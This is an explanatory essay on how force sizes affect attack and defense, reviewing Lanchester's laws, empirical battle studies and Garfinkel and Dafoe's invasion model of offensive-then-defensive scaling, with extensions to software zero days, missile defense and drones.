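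Biddle points out that this favors whichever side can choose where to concentrate, and that military writers usually expect that side to be the attacker. A smaller army can win if it fights the larger one a part at a time. The equations don't determine which side can do this, because they don't include geography or commanders' decisions.

Attempts to find Lanchester's laws in real battles have mostly failed. Biddle lists nine unsuccessful studies, including ones on the American Civil War and on sixty land engagements of the Second World War. He counts a 1954 study by J. H. Engel and a test of a more elaborate model on an Arab-Israeli war as partial successes, and judges the overall results inconclusive. The US Defense Department nevertheless built much of its combat modeling on Lanchester's equations.

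In another test, Lawrence compared force ratios with casualty ratios in 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. The Dupuy Institute reports no clear pattern in either set. One version of the 3:1 rule predicts that at three to one both sides lose the same fraction of their troops, which means the attacker has three times as many casualties. Only one engagement in each set came close to this. The two periods also looked much the same, although Lanchester had argued that concentrating troops gave a greater advantage in modern war, with its aimed long-range fire, than in earlier centuries.

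Part of the explanation is that one side usually runs or surrenders before it is destroyed. Many casualties come afterwards, and Lawrence's figures include prisoners. At the Battle of Tippermuir in 1644, a Royalist army routed a force of Scottish Covenanters, inflicting about 3,000 casualties and suffering one, which was allegedly self-inflicted. Lawrence left this battle off his chart because it was so extreme. He suggests that the force ratio helps determine who wins, and that winning or losing then helps determine the casualties.

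His charts are evidence against any single version of the laws fitting every battle. They can't rule out a square law in which α and β depend on each battle's troops, weapons and ground. But such a law is hard to refute, because an analyst who can choose α and β after the battle can match any final count of survivors. A fair test requires counts of each side's remaining soldiers at several points during the fighting. *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)* (Helmbold and Khan, 1986), a US Army study of 601 battles, had no such figures.

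Epstein objected that armies in Lanchester's model never retreat. In his own model, a defender losing more than a set share of its force each day, such as 5 percent, retreats until its losses fall. The attacker can press harder to keep the defender's losses high, but this raises its own losses too. The model therefore predicts both casualties and the movement of the front.

Kupchan doubts that retreating always reduces losses. At Jitra in Malaya in December 1941, a Punjabi detachment stopped a morning attempt by the Japanese to break through. Its commanders withdrew it at three that afternoon, and by half past four the Japanese had routed it. Soldiers who leave prepared positions are easier to hit, and an orderly withdrawal can turn into a collapse.

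In Epstein's model, small differences at the start can grow. The two sides' losses stay in a fixed ratio, for example 1.4 attackers for every defender. If 1,400 attackers face 1,000 defenders and lose 5 percent a day, the defenders also lose 5 percent, and the ratio of forces stays at 1.4 to 1. If 2,800 attackers face 1,000 defenders at the same loss rate, the attackers lose 140 on the first day and the defenders lose 100. The ratio rises from 2.80 to 2.96 in one day and to 3.14 after two. When Epstein had the defender retreat at a loss rate of 3 percent instead of 5 percent, the same side won, but the front's position changed by as much as 300 kilometers. Another analyst, Douglas Karo, found that adjusting the size or effectiveness of the forces by about 5 percent could change who won in some of Epstein's Persian Gulf cases, and intelligence agencies rarely know an enemy's fighting strength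 that precisely.

### The length of the front

If 20,000 soldiers attack 10,000, the ratio form gives the same result on a front of 10 kilometers as on one of 100. But the defenders have one soldier per meter on the shorter front and only one per ten meters on the longer one, where the attacker may find unguarded stretches. Analysts call the number of troops per kilometer of front the force-to-space ratio.

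The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued between the world wars that a defender needs a minimum density of troops to hold a line without gaps. Troops beyond that minimum add much less. Extra attackers also bring diminishing returns, because they crowd the roads and fields at the point of attack. As Biddle describes the argument, Liddell Hart thought better weapons were lowering the minimum every year, since fewer soldiers could cover the same ground. By the 1930s he believed Europe's armies were so dense that only an impractically large attack could succeed.

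In May 1940 the German army broke through the French line in the Ardennes and defeated France within weeks. This counted against Liddell Hart's forecast, but less against the idea of a minimum density, because the French had left that part of the line weak. But that argument requires knowing what the minimum was, and Kupchan found no rigorous study of where diminishing returns begin or how they depend on terrain, weather and weapons. It was also unclear whether crowding hurts an attacker mainly by leaving it no room to move or by making it an easier target.

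Mearsheimer revived the argument in 1983 and applied it to NATO. In his view, four things would decide whether a Soviet armored attack broke through: the relative strength of the forces, the terrain, the force-to-space ratio, and how quickly each side could reinforce the point of attack. A dense defense can hold its ground at first, but casualties gradually thin the line. If the attacker replaces its losses and the defender doesn't, the line eventually becomes thin enough to break. In this account, the initial number of troops matters less than how many arrive each day.

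Barry Posen, another participant in the debate, added that a successful attack makes the front longer. If an attacker pushes 30 kilometers forward through a gap 20 kilometers wide, the 20 kilometers of old front become 80, because each side now has to guard two 30-kilometer flanks as well as the head of the advance. The attacker must use more and more of its troops to protect its flanks, while the defender risks being spread so thin that the attacker can break through again. The longer front hurts whichever side runs short of troops first.

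Force-to-space ratios also matter for disarmament. In 1989 NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack, partly by setting equal numbers for both sides. Suppose a brigade can hold 10 kilometers, and 10 brigades defend a 100-kilometer front against 20 attacking brigades. If both sides disband half their brigades, the attacker still has a two-to-one advantage, but the five remaining defending brigades can cover only half the front. A treaty that left the ratio between the two sides unchanged could therefore make an invasion easier. Biddle and colleagues studied thinly held fronts in *Defense at Low Force Levels* (1991).

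A contest success function can account for all this by taking the length of the front as a third input, alongside A and D. Doubling both armies would then have much the same effect as halving the front.

### Estimating the function from battles

Another way to find a contest success function is to fit one to the record. With a weight w for the defender's advantage, the ratio form can be rewritten as

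ln(P / (1 − P)) = m ln(A/D) − ln w

where ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of the attacker's odds of winning. If the formula is right, plotting it against the logarithm of the force ratio gives a straight line whose slope is m. Statisticians call this kind of fit logistic regression.

Using the middle of each range as the force ratio allows a rough fit to Lawrence's figures. For Western Europe in 1944, m = 3 with no advantage to the defender gives attackers a 78 percent chance of winning in the range from 1.15 to 1.88 and 92 percent in the range from 1.95 to 2.56. They won 79 and 90 percent of the time. For Soviet attacks on the Germans in 1943, a much flatter curve fits better. With m = 1 and w = 1.5, the predicted chances in the three ranges are 33, 49 and 62 percent, and the actual success rates were 30, 50 and 56 percent.

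With only 30 Soviet attacks, these values could easily be quite inaccurate, but the difference between the fronts is large. Applying the western values to the Soviets' best-supported attacks gives an expected success rate of 93 percent, but only 56 percent succeeded. The fronts differed this much even though the fighting was less than two years apart and one army fought on both, so it seems unlikely that any single value of m holds for ground war in general.

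Helmbold and Khan ran a similar analysis on a larger scale. They fitted logistic curves to more than 400 battles from outside the Second World War, drawn from the 601 that the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) had compiled for the Army. The battles of that war did not fit the pattern of the others, and Helmbold and Khan list several possible explanations. They also warn that typing errors, omissions and unclear categories in the data weakened some of their results.

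Jia and Skaperdas review what economists and political scientists have done with the same database, and find very little work that estimates a contest success function directly. One obstacle is that for Second World War battles, which make up the largest part of the data, HERO recorded only the ratio of the two sides' combat power and not the separate totals. An analyst can fit the ratio form to such data but not the difference form, which requires the difference between the totals.

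The historians who scored each army's morale and leadership knew who had won, and may have scored the winners higher because of it. Reiter and Stam, two political scientists who used the data in 1998, argued that this bias would have produced strong links between victory and nearly every score, but they found only a few. Their argument is only partly reassuring, because the historians could have favored winners when scoring leadership but not when scoring supplies.

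The most detailed results come from a 2002 study by Rotte and Schmidt, which relates the attacker's chance of winning to nine features of the battle. Jia and Skaperdas report these estimates:

| Feature of the battle | Change in the attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Better leadership | +45 percentage points |
| Better morale | +27 |
| Better intelligence | +26 |
| Better logistics | +20 |
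| Surprise | +14 |
| Force ratio higher by 1 | +5 |
| Better technology | −6, not statistically significant |

The average force ratio in the data was about 2.2. Under the lottery rule, the simplest formula, raising it to 3.2 would increase the attacker's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points, which isn't far from the estimate of 5. Rotte and Schmidt conclude that superior numbers have remained crucial throughout history. Leadership has a far larger effect in their table, but it is also the score most open to hindsight, since a general's reputation depends heavily on winning.

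The effect of numbers is also hard to measure because commanders send more troops where they expect a harder fight. High force ratios therefore tend to go with difficult attacks, which makes extra troops look less useful than they are. Commanders may also add troops to a battle that is going badly, or pull them out of one they have already won, so the result also affects the force ratio. Jia and Skaperdas recommend removing battles in which this is likely. They also suggest looking for something that affected how many troops a side sent but had no other influence on the result. They expect the problem to be smaller in large battles, where each side commits its force at the start.

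Hwang, in 2009, used the database to ask which of the two main formulas fits better. The method puts both into one larger family. In a simplified version, an army of size x has the score

f(x) = exp(c(x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ))

and wins with a probability equal to its share of the two scores. Here c is a constant. Setting γ to 0 gives the difference form, and as γ approaches 1 the rule approaches the ratio form with m = c. An analyst can estimate γ from the battles and see which end it is nearer to. Using numbers of soldiers to measure effort, Hwang concluded that the ratio form fits European wars of the seventeenth century.

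This is the most direct evidence for the ratio form in war, but it covers only one century of armies with pikes and muskets. Studies of sports suggest how hard it is to identify the exact form. Jia found that basketball data favored the version of the difference form in which luck follows a normal distribution, but a study of the 1986 baseball season found almost no difference between that version and the standard one. Both sports supply many more contests than wars do, under fixed rules and with reliable scores.

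### How armies use their troops

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argued that how armies use their forces matters more than numbers and weapons, which the study of war had overemphasized. He called the skilled way of using forces the modern system. Troops spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders arrange themselves in depth and hold back reserves. An army that fights like this can survive modern firepower, while one that advances in the open may lose to a smaller enemy.

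According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle sorted existing explanations of victory into those based on numbers, technology and the use of forces, and found that none had solid empirical support. His 1989 survey had already drawn attention to the use of forces, singling out the idea that a deep defense with counterattacks makes attacks weak, while a shallow, passive defense gives attackers their best opportunities. The same troops on the same front could therefore face very different odds, depending on how the defense is organized.

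Davis notes that in the 1991 Gulf War, American generals knew the Iraqis had not detected where the coalition was concentrating its army. Coalition aircraft would also have made it difficult for the Iraqis to move troops in response. He thinks a much smaller coalition army could have broken through on a narrow front and surrounded the defenders. A calculation based on total troop numbers would not have shown this possibility.

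Biddle's argument is hard to use for prediction. He conceded that forecasts based on how armies fight had a poor record too. Jonathan Shimshoni, whose work Biddle had reviewed in 1989, went further. He attributed success to commanders' entrepreneurial skill, and thought nobody could turn that skill into a measure of attack against defense before a war. If he is right, the best explanation of past battles may do little to predict the next one. Rotte and Schmidt also found that numbers still played a role after accounting for leadership, morale and surprise.

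To include skill in a contest success function, analysts usually multiply a side's troops by some factor. Posen thought the usual scores overvalued firepower and undervalued NATO's spending on command and logistics, so he raised NATO's scores by half. If applied to the estimate of 81 Armored Division Equivalents for the Pact and 46 for NATO, this would raise NATO's total to 69 and cut the Pact's advantage from 1.76 to 1.17. The adjustment adds the equivalent of 23 divisions, far more than the one or two that people were debating whether to add or remove.

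## How does Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model work?

Garfinkel and Dafoe include the length of the front in a contest success function by dividing a border into points where an attack could come. They calculate how many soldiers get through at each point and add up the results. Biddle and colleagues had already built a far more detailed model of the same problem, with several dozen parameters. Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted one simple enough to show how an attacker's prospects change when both armies grow.

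### One sector at a time

A 100-kilometer border, for example, might be divided into ten sectors. Two numbers describe the fighting in each sector. B is the number of attackers needed to overcome each defender. M is the largest force that either side can usefully put in the sector, because beyond that point crowding outweighs the benefit of extra troops.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example, B is 2, and they measure armies in units of the largest useful force, so M is 1. Suppose one unit is 10,000 troops. If 10,000 attackers enter a sector with 1,000 defenders, they lose 2,000 and the other 8,000 get through. If the sector has 5,000 defenders, the attackers lose all 10,000. Sending 12,000 wouldn't help, because the sector has no room for the extra 2,000.

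The attacker's losses in a sector depend only on how many defenders are there, so it loses fewer troops by entering fewer sectors. Suppose that every sector has 1,000 defenders and the attacker has 10,000 troops. If it sends them all into one sector, it loses 2,000 and 8,000 get through. If it sends 5,000 into each of two sectors, it loses 2,000 in each and 6,000 get through. If it spreads them evenly over ten sectors, it loses all of them. The attacker should therefore fill one sector to its limit before it enters another.

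The attacker has to choose its sectors unpredictably, since a defender who could guess them would move troops there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that these two plans form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

The model assumes a forward defense, in which the defender keeps most of its army near the border. An army that held back large reserves could still fight the attackers who got through.

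### The formula

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the whole rule as one expression. It is easier to read in three parts:

E[S] = Σ max{0, aᵢ − B·d}, added up from i = 1 to N

aᵢ = max{0, min{M, A − M(i − 1)}}

d = min{M, D/N}

A and D are again the sizes of the attacking and defending armies, and N is the number of sectors. E[S] is the expected number of attackers who get through the line.

The third line gives d, the number of defenders in each sector. It is the defending army divided by the number of sectors, unless that would be more than a sector can hold.

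The second line gives aᵢ, the number of attackers in sector i. The sectors are numbered in the order the attacker fills them, which may differ from their order on the map. With 2.5 units, the attacker puts 1 in the first sector, 1 in the second, and the remaining 0.5 in the third. For the fourth, A − M(i − 1) is −0.5, and the "max" turns this into zero because an army can't send a negative number of troops.

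The first line subtracts the attackers' losses, B·d, from the attackers in each sector and adds up what is left. The "max" counts a failed attack as zero. Without it, a failed attack could count as a negative number and cancel out soldiers who broke through in another sector.

### What happens when equal armies grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe graph the case of ten sectors with B = 2 and M = 1. The table shows the formula's results for armies of equal size.

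| Size of each army | Sectors attacked | Defenders in each sector | Attackers through in each attacked sector | Total through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

As the armies grow, the attacker can fill more sectors but loses more troops in each. The extra sector outweighs the heavier losses when the armies grow from one unit to two, but not when they grow from three to four. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, because growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

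The curve is jagged between these whole numbers. If each army has 2.5 units, the attacker fills two sectors and gets 0.5 units through in each. Its remaining 0.5 units would meet 0.25 units of defenders in a third sector and all be lost. In total, 1.0 unit gets through, less than when each army has 2 or 3 units. This dip comes from dividing the front into only ten large sectors. If the same 100 kilometers had 100 sectors with room for 1,000 troops each, and each army had 25,000 troops, 12,500 attackers would get through, the highest point on the curve.

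With a stronger defense, the number of attackers who get through starts to fall at a smaller army size. With B = 3, as in the 3:1 rule, an attacker facing an army of equal size gets 0.7 units through when each side has 1 unit, 0.8 when each has 2, and 0.3 when each has 3. Nobody gets through once each army has more than about 3.3 units.

The attacker's early gain appears only when success is measured by the number of troops that get through. As a share of the attacking army, that number falls from the start, from 80 percent to 60, 40, 20 and 0 in the table. The count is the better measure if the attacker needs a certain number of soldiers to hold the ground it takes. But for a government that cares mainly about how many soldiers it loses for each one that crosses the border, larger armies favor the defender at every size.

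### When no attacking army is large enough

The formula also covers unequal armies. With the same ten sectors, the number of units that get through is:

| | 1 attacking | 2 attacking | 5 attacking | 10 attacking | 20 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 defending | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 defending | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 defending | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 defending | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
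| 5 defending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with 10 units fills the whole front, so another 10 units add nothing. Five defending units can stop an attacking army of any size, because they put 0.5 units in each sector, enough to stop the 1 unit of attackers that fits there.

In general, every attack fails once the defenders in each sector can stop a full-strength attack there. This happens when B·D/N is at least M, or

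D ≥ NM/B

With ten sectors, M = 1 and B = 2, the threshold is 5 units, or 50,000 troops. It doubles if the front is twice as long, and halves if each sector has room for half as many troops or if each defender can stop four attackers instead of two.

The ratio form has no such threshold. At m = 1, it gives a million attackers a 0.95 chance of beating 50,000 defenders. In the invasion model, the same million attackers fail, because only 100,000 can fit along the front and the defenders can stop exactly that many.

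This result depends on M being a strict limit. If attackers could fit 12,000 troops into a sector, even inefficiently, 5,000 defenders might not hold it. Crowding probably reduces an army's effectiveness gradually, so it seems safer to treat NM/B as the approximate number of troops beyond which extra attackers help little.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a wall to show why a defender benefits from covering a whole border. If the wall runs along only half the border, the attacker can go around it. A complete wall costs about twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome.

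Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the line along its border with Belgium, and Germany planned its 1940 invasion to take advantage of the gap. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, according to a history they cite. They therefore think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better in the war if both sides had spent twice as much.

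That depends on what France would have bought. If it had spent the extra money on stronger forts in the same places, the gap would have remained, and Germany would have had twice the army to send through it. The French defense was also uneven, and the Germans knew where the forts were, whereas the model's defender spreads out evenly because any sector might be attacked. The example supports covering the whole front, but it doesn't test the formula.

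### Two measures of the offense-defense balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures that summarize a contest success function.

Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of forces. If R* is the defender's force divided by the attacker's, then

F_R*(D) = F(D/R*, D)

When R* = 1, the armies are equal and the measure gives the totals in the first table: 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0. When R* = 0.5, the attacker has twice the defender's force and each of these figures doubles. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had suggested a similar measure, the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe's version allows any ratio of resources and any measure of success.

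Ratio-for-success works the other way around. It starts with a level of success, S*, and compares the defender's force with the smallest attacking force that reaches it:

R_S*(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A higher ratio-for-success means that attacking is easier. Suppose the attacker wants to get one unit through the line and the defender has two units. If the attacker fills one sector with one unit, 0.6 units get through. It can get the other 0.4 through by sending 0.8 units into a second sector, where it loses 0.4. The smallest sufficient army is therefore 1.8 units, and the ratio-for-success is 2/1.8, or about 1.11.

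| Defending army | Smallest army that gets one unit through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

With 4.5 defending units, the attacker has to fill all ten sectors to get a single unit through, and the ratio falls to 0.45. With more defending units than that, no attacking army is large enough to get a unit through, so the ratio is undefined.

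Attacking looks hard at the top of the table partly because S* is fixed. An attacker who wants 10,000 soldiers across the border has to bring at least 10,000, even if the border is almost undefended. A thin defense would be much easier to beat if the attacker wanted only 1,000 across.

Ratio-for-success extends two older definitions. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, defined the balance as the ratio of attacking to defending investment that an attacker needs to win. If it takes $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition implies that $6 million must be just enough to defeat $2 million.

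In the invasion model, the number of soldiers the attacker needs per defender varies with the size of the defending force. To get one unit through this border, the attacker needs 1.4 soldiers for each defender when the defender has one unit, 0.9 when it has two and 1.25 when it has four. Under the ratio form, a single ratio would be enough, because doubling both forces changes nothing.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Because they start from the defender's actual forces, their ratio can change as those forces grow, although Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Glaser and Kaufmann don't draw attention to this. The inverse of their ratio is the ratio-for-success for an attack that either succeeds or fails, where S* is certain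 success. Garfinkel and Dafoe's version also allows for partial success and probabilities of success.

If an attacking soldier costs twice as much as a defending one, perhaps because attackers need more vehicles, the value of 1.11 for two defending units falls to about 0.56.

Lynn-Jones later gave up on finding one definition and argued in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001) that scholars should accept that there are several offense-defense balances and several theories about them. He also reported that critics accused Glaser and Kaufmann of confusing the balance with power and skill. A contest success function addresses part of this criticism because it takes the sizes of the armies as inputs, A and D, and the balance depends on what the function does with them. Skill is harder to separate because the analyst has to choose whether to represent better-trained defenders in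 the invasion model as a larger D or a higher B.

### Where chance comes in

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example, the two armies' plans fully determine how many attacking soldiers get through, although Garfinkel and Dafoe call this number an expected value. Even if the attacker chooses at random which sectors to attack, the same number gets through, because every sector has the same terrain and the same number of defenders.

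Chance matters if the defender spreads its troops unevenly. Suppose one attacking unit faces two defending units. With an even defense, each sector has 0.2 defenders, and 0.6 attackers get through for certain. If the defender instead secretly puts 0.5 in each of four sectors and leaves the other six empty, an attacker choosing at random has a 40 percent chance of losing everyone and otherwise loses nobody, so the average number getting through is still 0.6.

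The defender might prefer to gamble like this if the attacker needs at least 0.5 units across the border to hold a bridgehead, because the even defense would then always fail, while the uneven one would work 40 percent of the time. But if the attacker finds out which sectors are empty, the uneven defense always fails too, and the whole attacking unit gets through. In the model, both sides care only about the average, so neither has a reason to gamble.

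Garfinkel and Dafoe say their model resembles Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. In the usual version, whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and the margin doesn't matter. The commanders generally have to choose their plans at random, because an opponent who knew the plan could narrowly beat each strong force or avoid it. Commanders in the invasion model mostly don't need to do this, because every surviving attacker counts toward the result.

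### Surprise, and the Normandy landings

The model simplifies by assuming that losses are linear and fighting in each sector continues until one side is gone, that all sectors are alike, that no reinforcements arrive, and that the attack is a surprise. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine each assumption in an appendix and report that reasonable changes, including adding reinforcements and using a more realistic rule for losses, don't undermine the basic mechanism. Such changes can still alter the numerical results a great deal.

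Surprise has a large effect. If each side has one unit and the defender must cover all ten sectors, 0.8 units get through. If the defender can narrow the possible targets to five sectors, 0.6 get through. If it can narrow them to two, it can put 0.5 units in each and stop the attack completely. N is therefore better understood as the number of sectors the defender thinks might be attacked than as the total number of sectors.

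Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies depended on far outnumbering the Germans at the landing beaches. They ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced the Germans to guard more of the coast. In the model, this raises N, the number of sectors. If both sides have four units and deception doubles N from ten to twenty, the number of attacking units that get through triples from 0.8 to 2.4.

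Other details of the landings also fit the model. Attacking from the sea was so difficult that the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the Germans despite outnumbering them locally, which corresponds to a high B. The Allies also seem to have been close to the limit on how many troops they could usefully concentrate in one place, since Sword Beach was seriously congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended every beach where they thought a landing plausible, and that if both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve their aims.

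Nobody can check either suggestion. Normandy supports including surprise, local superiority and crowding in the model, but one battle can't show how results change with the size of both armies. Testing OD-scaling would require comparing similar invasions at different force levels. The model of Biddle and colleagues also predicts OD-scaling, which suggests that the pattern isn't just a product of Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplifications, but that model's prediction also needs testing against real invasions.

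### Different ground and different losses

Real sectors differ, so the defender must calculate M/B separately for each one to find how many troops it needs there to stop every possible attack. Suppose that five of the ten sectors are mountainous and each defender there can stop four attackers instead of two. The defender then needs 0.25 units in each mountain sector and 0.5 in each of the others, or 3.75 in total instead of 5. It should no longer spread its troops evenly, and it can lose the war if it misjudges the terrain.

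The assumption of linear losses is harder to replace. Under Lanchester's square law, where soldiers aim at individual enemies, an attacker who greatly outnumbers the defenders loses fewer troops. If two to one is still the break-even ratio, each defender must be four times as deadly as each attacker under this law. With an even defense, the number of attackers who get through a sector is then the square root of a² − 4d², where a and d are the numbers of attackers and defenders there.

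| Size of each army | Through, linear losses | Through, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker still gains at first and still fails completely at five units, but more of its troops get through in between and its prospects collapse more suddenly.

Under the square law, the defender should also deploy its troops differently, because a few defenders in every sector accomplish little against a much larger attacking force. If each side has three units, the defender could instead hold six sectors with 0.5 units each and leave four empty. An attacker who can't tell which are empty then gets all three units through in 40 percent of its attacks and none in the rest, for an average of 1.2 units instead of 2.4. The same plan brings the average back to its value under the linear law for every army in the table.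 But the outcome then depends heavily on luck, and a single reconnaissance flight could ruin the defense by revealing the empty sectors.

### Attacks in waves

The model has only one round of fighting, in which both sides use everything they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe say in a footnote that their general framework can't represent reinforcements or successive waves of attackers. They expect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the basic scaling pattern, but say they haven't explored this in depth.

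Attacking in waves could undermine the claim that 50,000 defenders can stop any army. If 10,000 attackers enter a sector with 5,000 defenders and both forces are destroyed, the sector has room for another 10,000 attackers. If no defenders have moved in, this second wave gets through without a fight. The attacker has then broken the line with 20,000 troops, although in the one-round model even a million would fail.

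Whether later waves succeed depends on how the defender redeploys. If it spreads its remaining 45,000 troops evenly over the ten sectors before the second wave arrives, 4,500 meet the wave and 1,000 attackers get through. If it can bring the attacked sector back up to 5,000, the second wave fails as well. This matters even in Garfinkel and Dafoe's own example, Normandy, where the Allies landed in several waves. A full front can hold against an army of any size only while the defender replaces its losses at the point of attack as fast as the attacker can send the next wave.

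## If both sides add forces, who gains?

In the invasion model, growth in both armies helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern, OD-scaling, in any conflict that meets four conditions. They describe a conflict as a set of points an attacker could strike, such as stretches of border, flaws in a program or flight paths toward a ship. Each side covers some of these points, and can cover any one of them only up to a limit.

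### The four conditions

Local defense superiority means that an attack on a fully covered point achieves almost nothing. In the example with ten sectors, each defender stops two attackers, so no attack can take a sector full of defenders. Suppose each defender stopped only half an attacker. With one unit on each side, 0.95 units would get through. With five on each side, 3.75 would get through, and with ten, when both armies fill the whole front, 5 would. The attacker would gain throughout this growth, and the defender would never regain the advantage.

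Defensive saturation means that a large enough defender covers every sector fully. This doesn't happen if the number of sectors grows along with the armies. With one unit on each side and ten sectors, 0.8 units get through. Doubling both the forces and the sectors raises that to 1.6, and each further doubling of both doubles it again.

Before saturation, there must be some level of investment at which the attacker has far more coverage than the defender at one or more points and gains something there. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". If the defender always learned which sectors the attacker had chosen and could move its whole army there in time, an attacker of equal size would fail whether the armies were small or large, so there would be no early gain for later growth to reverse.

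Aggregative success means that an attack fails overall if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere. The second part doesn't hold for an attacker that has to break through in all ten sectors at once. It could never do so with an army of equal size, so growth wouldn't help it even at first. The first part doesn't hold if an attacker counts a beaten assault as useful because it used up the defender's ammunition. In that case, a fully covered front no longer reduces the attacker's success to zero.

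These conditions are sufficient for OD-scaling but not necessary. The attacker's success starts at zero when nobody has invested anything, rises while there are gaps to exploit, and returns to zero once the defender has closed them all. The early rise is almost guaranteed, since an attacker with no forces can't succeed at anything, so the later fall is the more interesting claim. The conditions don't determine how much both sides must invest before success starts to fall, and the amount could be more than anyone has.

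### Ten flaws in a program

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main example is the search for flaws in software. A zero day is a flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero days in Windows. In the model, the attacker gains a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. "The defender" means everyone with an interest in fixing the software.

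Let N be the number of flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. The expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min{N, A} · (N − min{N, D}) / N

The attacker finds min{N, A} flaws, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 10 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
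|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. An attacker who needs only one zero day must make an effort of 1.1 when the defender's effort is 1, 2 when it is 5, and 10 when it is 9.

In a program with 10,000 flaws, two sides that find five each will almost never find the same one. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that, for this reason, defenders' searches do little to deprive attackers of zero days. If so, growth on both sides would help attackers. The model gives the same result when effort is small compared with the number of flaws, and a different result only once defenders can find a large share of them.

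The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left. It also assumes that the defender repairs each flaw the moment they find it.

Independence matters because two similar tools might find similar flaws. Suppose the attacker makes an effort of 7 and the defender an effort of 5. If their discoveries are independent, the attacker expects 3.5 zero days. If both find the flaws in the same order, the defender also finds the attacker's first 5, which leaves only 2. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous because more effort on both sides might help attackers, but overlap between the two sides' tools would help defenders. They thought defenders would gain decisively in the long run if they could find most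 of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

### Missiles and drones

For missile defense, Garfinkel and Dafoe take a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. They use a model from a textbook by Washburn and Kress in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

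E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles and D the number of interceptors. For example, let P be 0.5 and Q be 0.8, with two interceptors for each missile. A missile then survives both interceptors with probability 0.25 and hits the ship with probability 0.2. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors score two hits on average, and 100 missiles against 200 score 20. At a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, the number of hits grows in proportion to the size of the attack, without limit.

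The share of missiles that hit stays at 20 percent, but the number of hits grows, and a ship can survive only so many. If each missile hits or misses independently of the others, the ship escapes untouched about 11 percent of the time against ten missiles and 1 percent against 20, even with twice as many interceptors. To hold the average near two hits against 100 missiles, it would need five or six interceptors per missile, or 500 to 600 in total, which is a 25- to 30-fold increase in defense to match a tenfold increase in attack.

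Missile defense does not meet the saturation condition. A ship could in principle fire enough interceptors to form a wall, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this could work, because the interceptors would get in one another's way or destroy one another, and a ship can carry only so many. They conclude that larger numbers on both sides probably favor the attacker at every scale.

Defending drones also try to destroy attacking ones before they reach a target, but a defensive wall is more plausible with drones because they can hover, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers one after another. Suppose a hovering drone could guard a patch of air 100 meters square. A dome with a radius of one kilometer has a surface of about 6.3 square kilometers, so about 630 drones could cover it however many attackers came.

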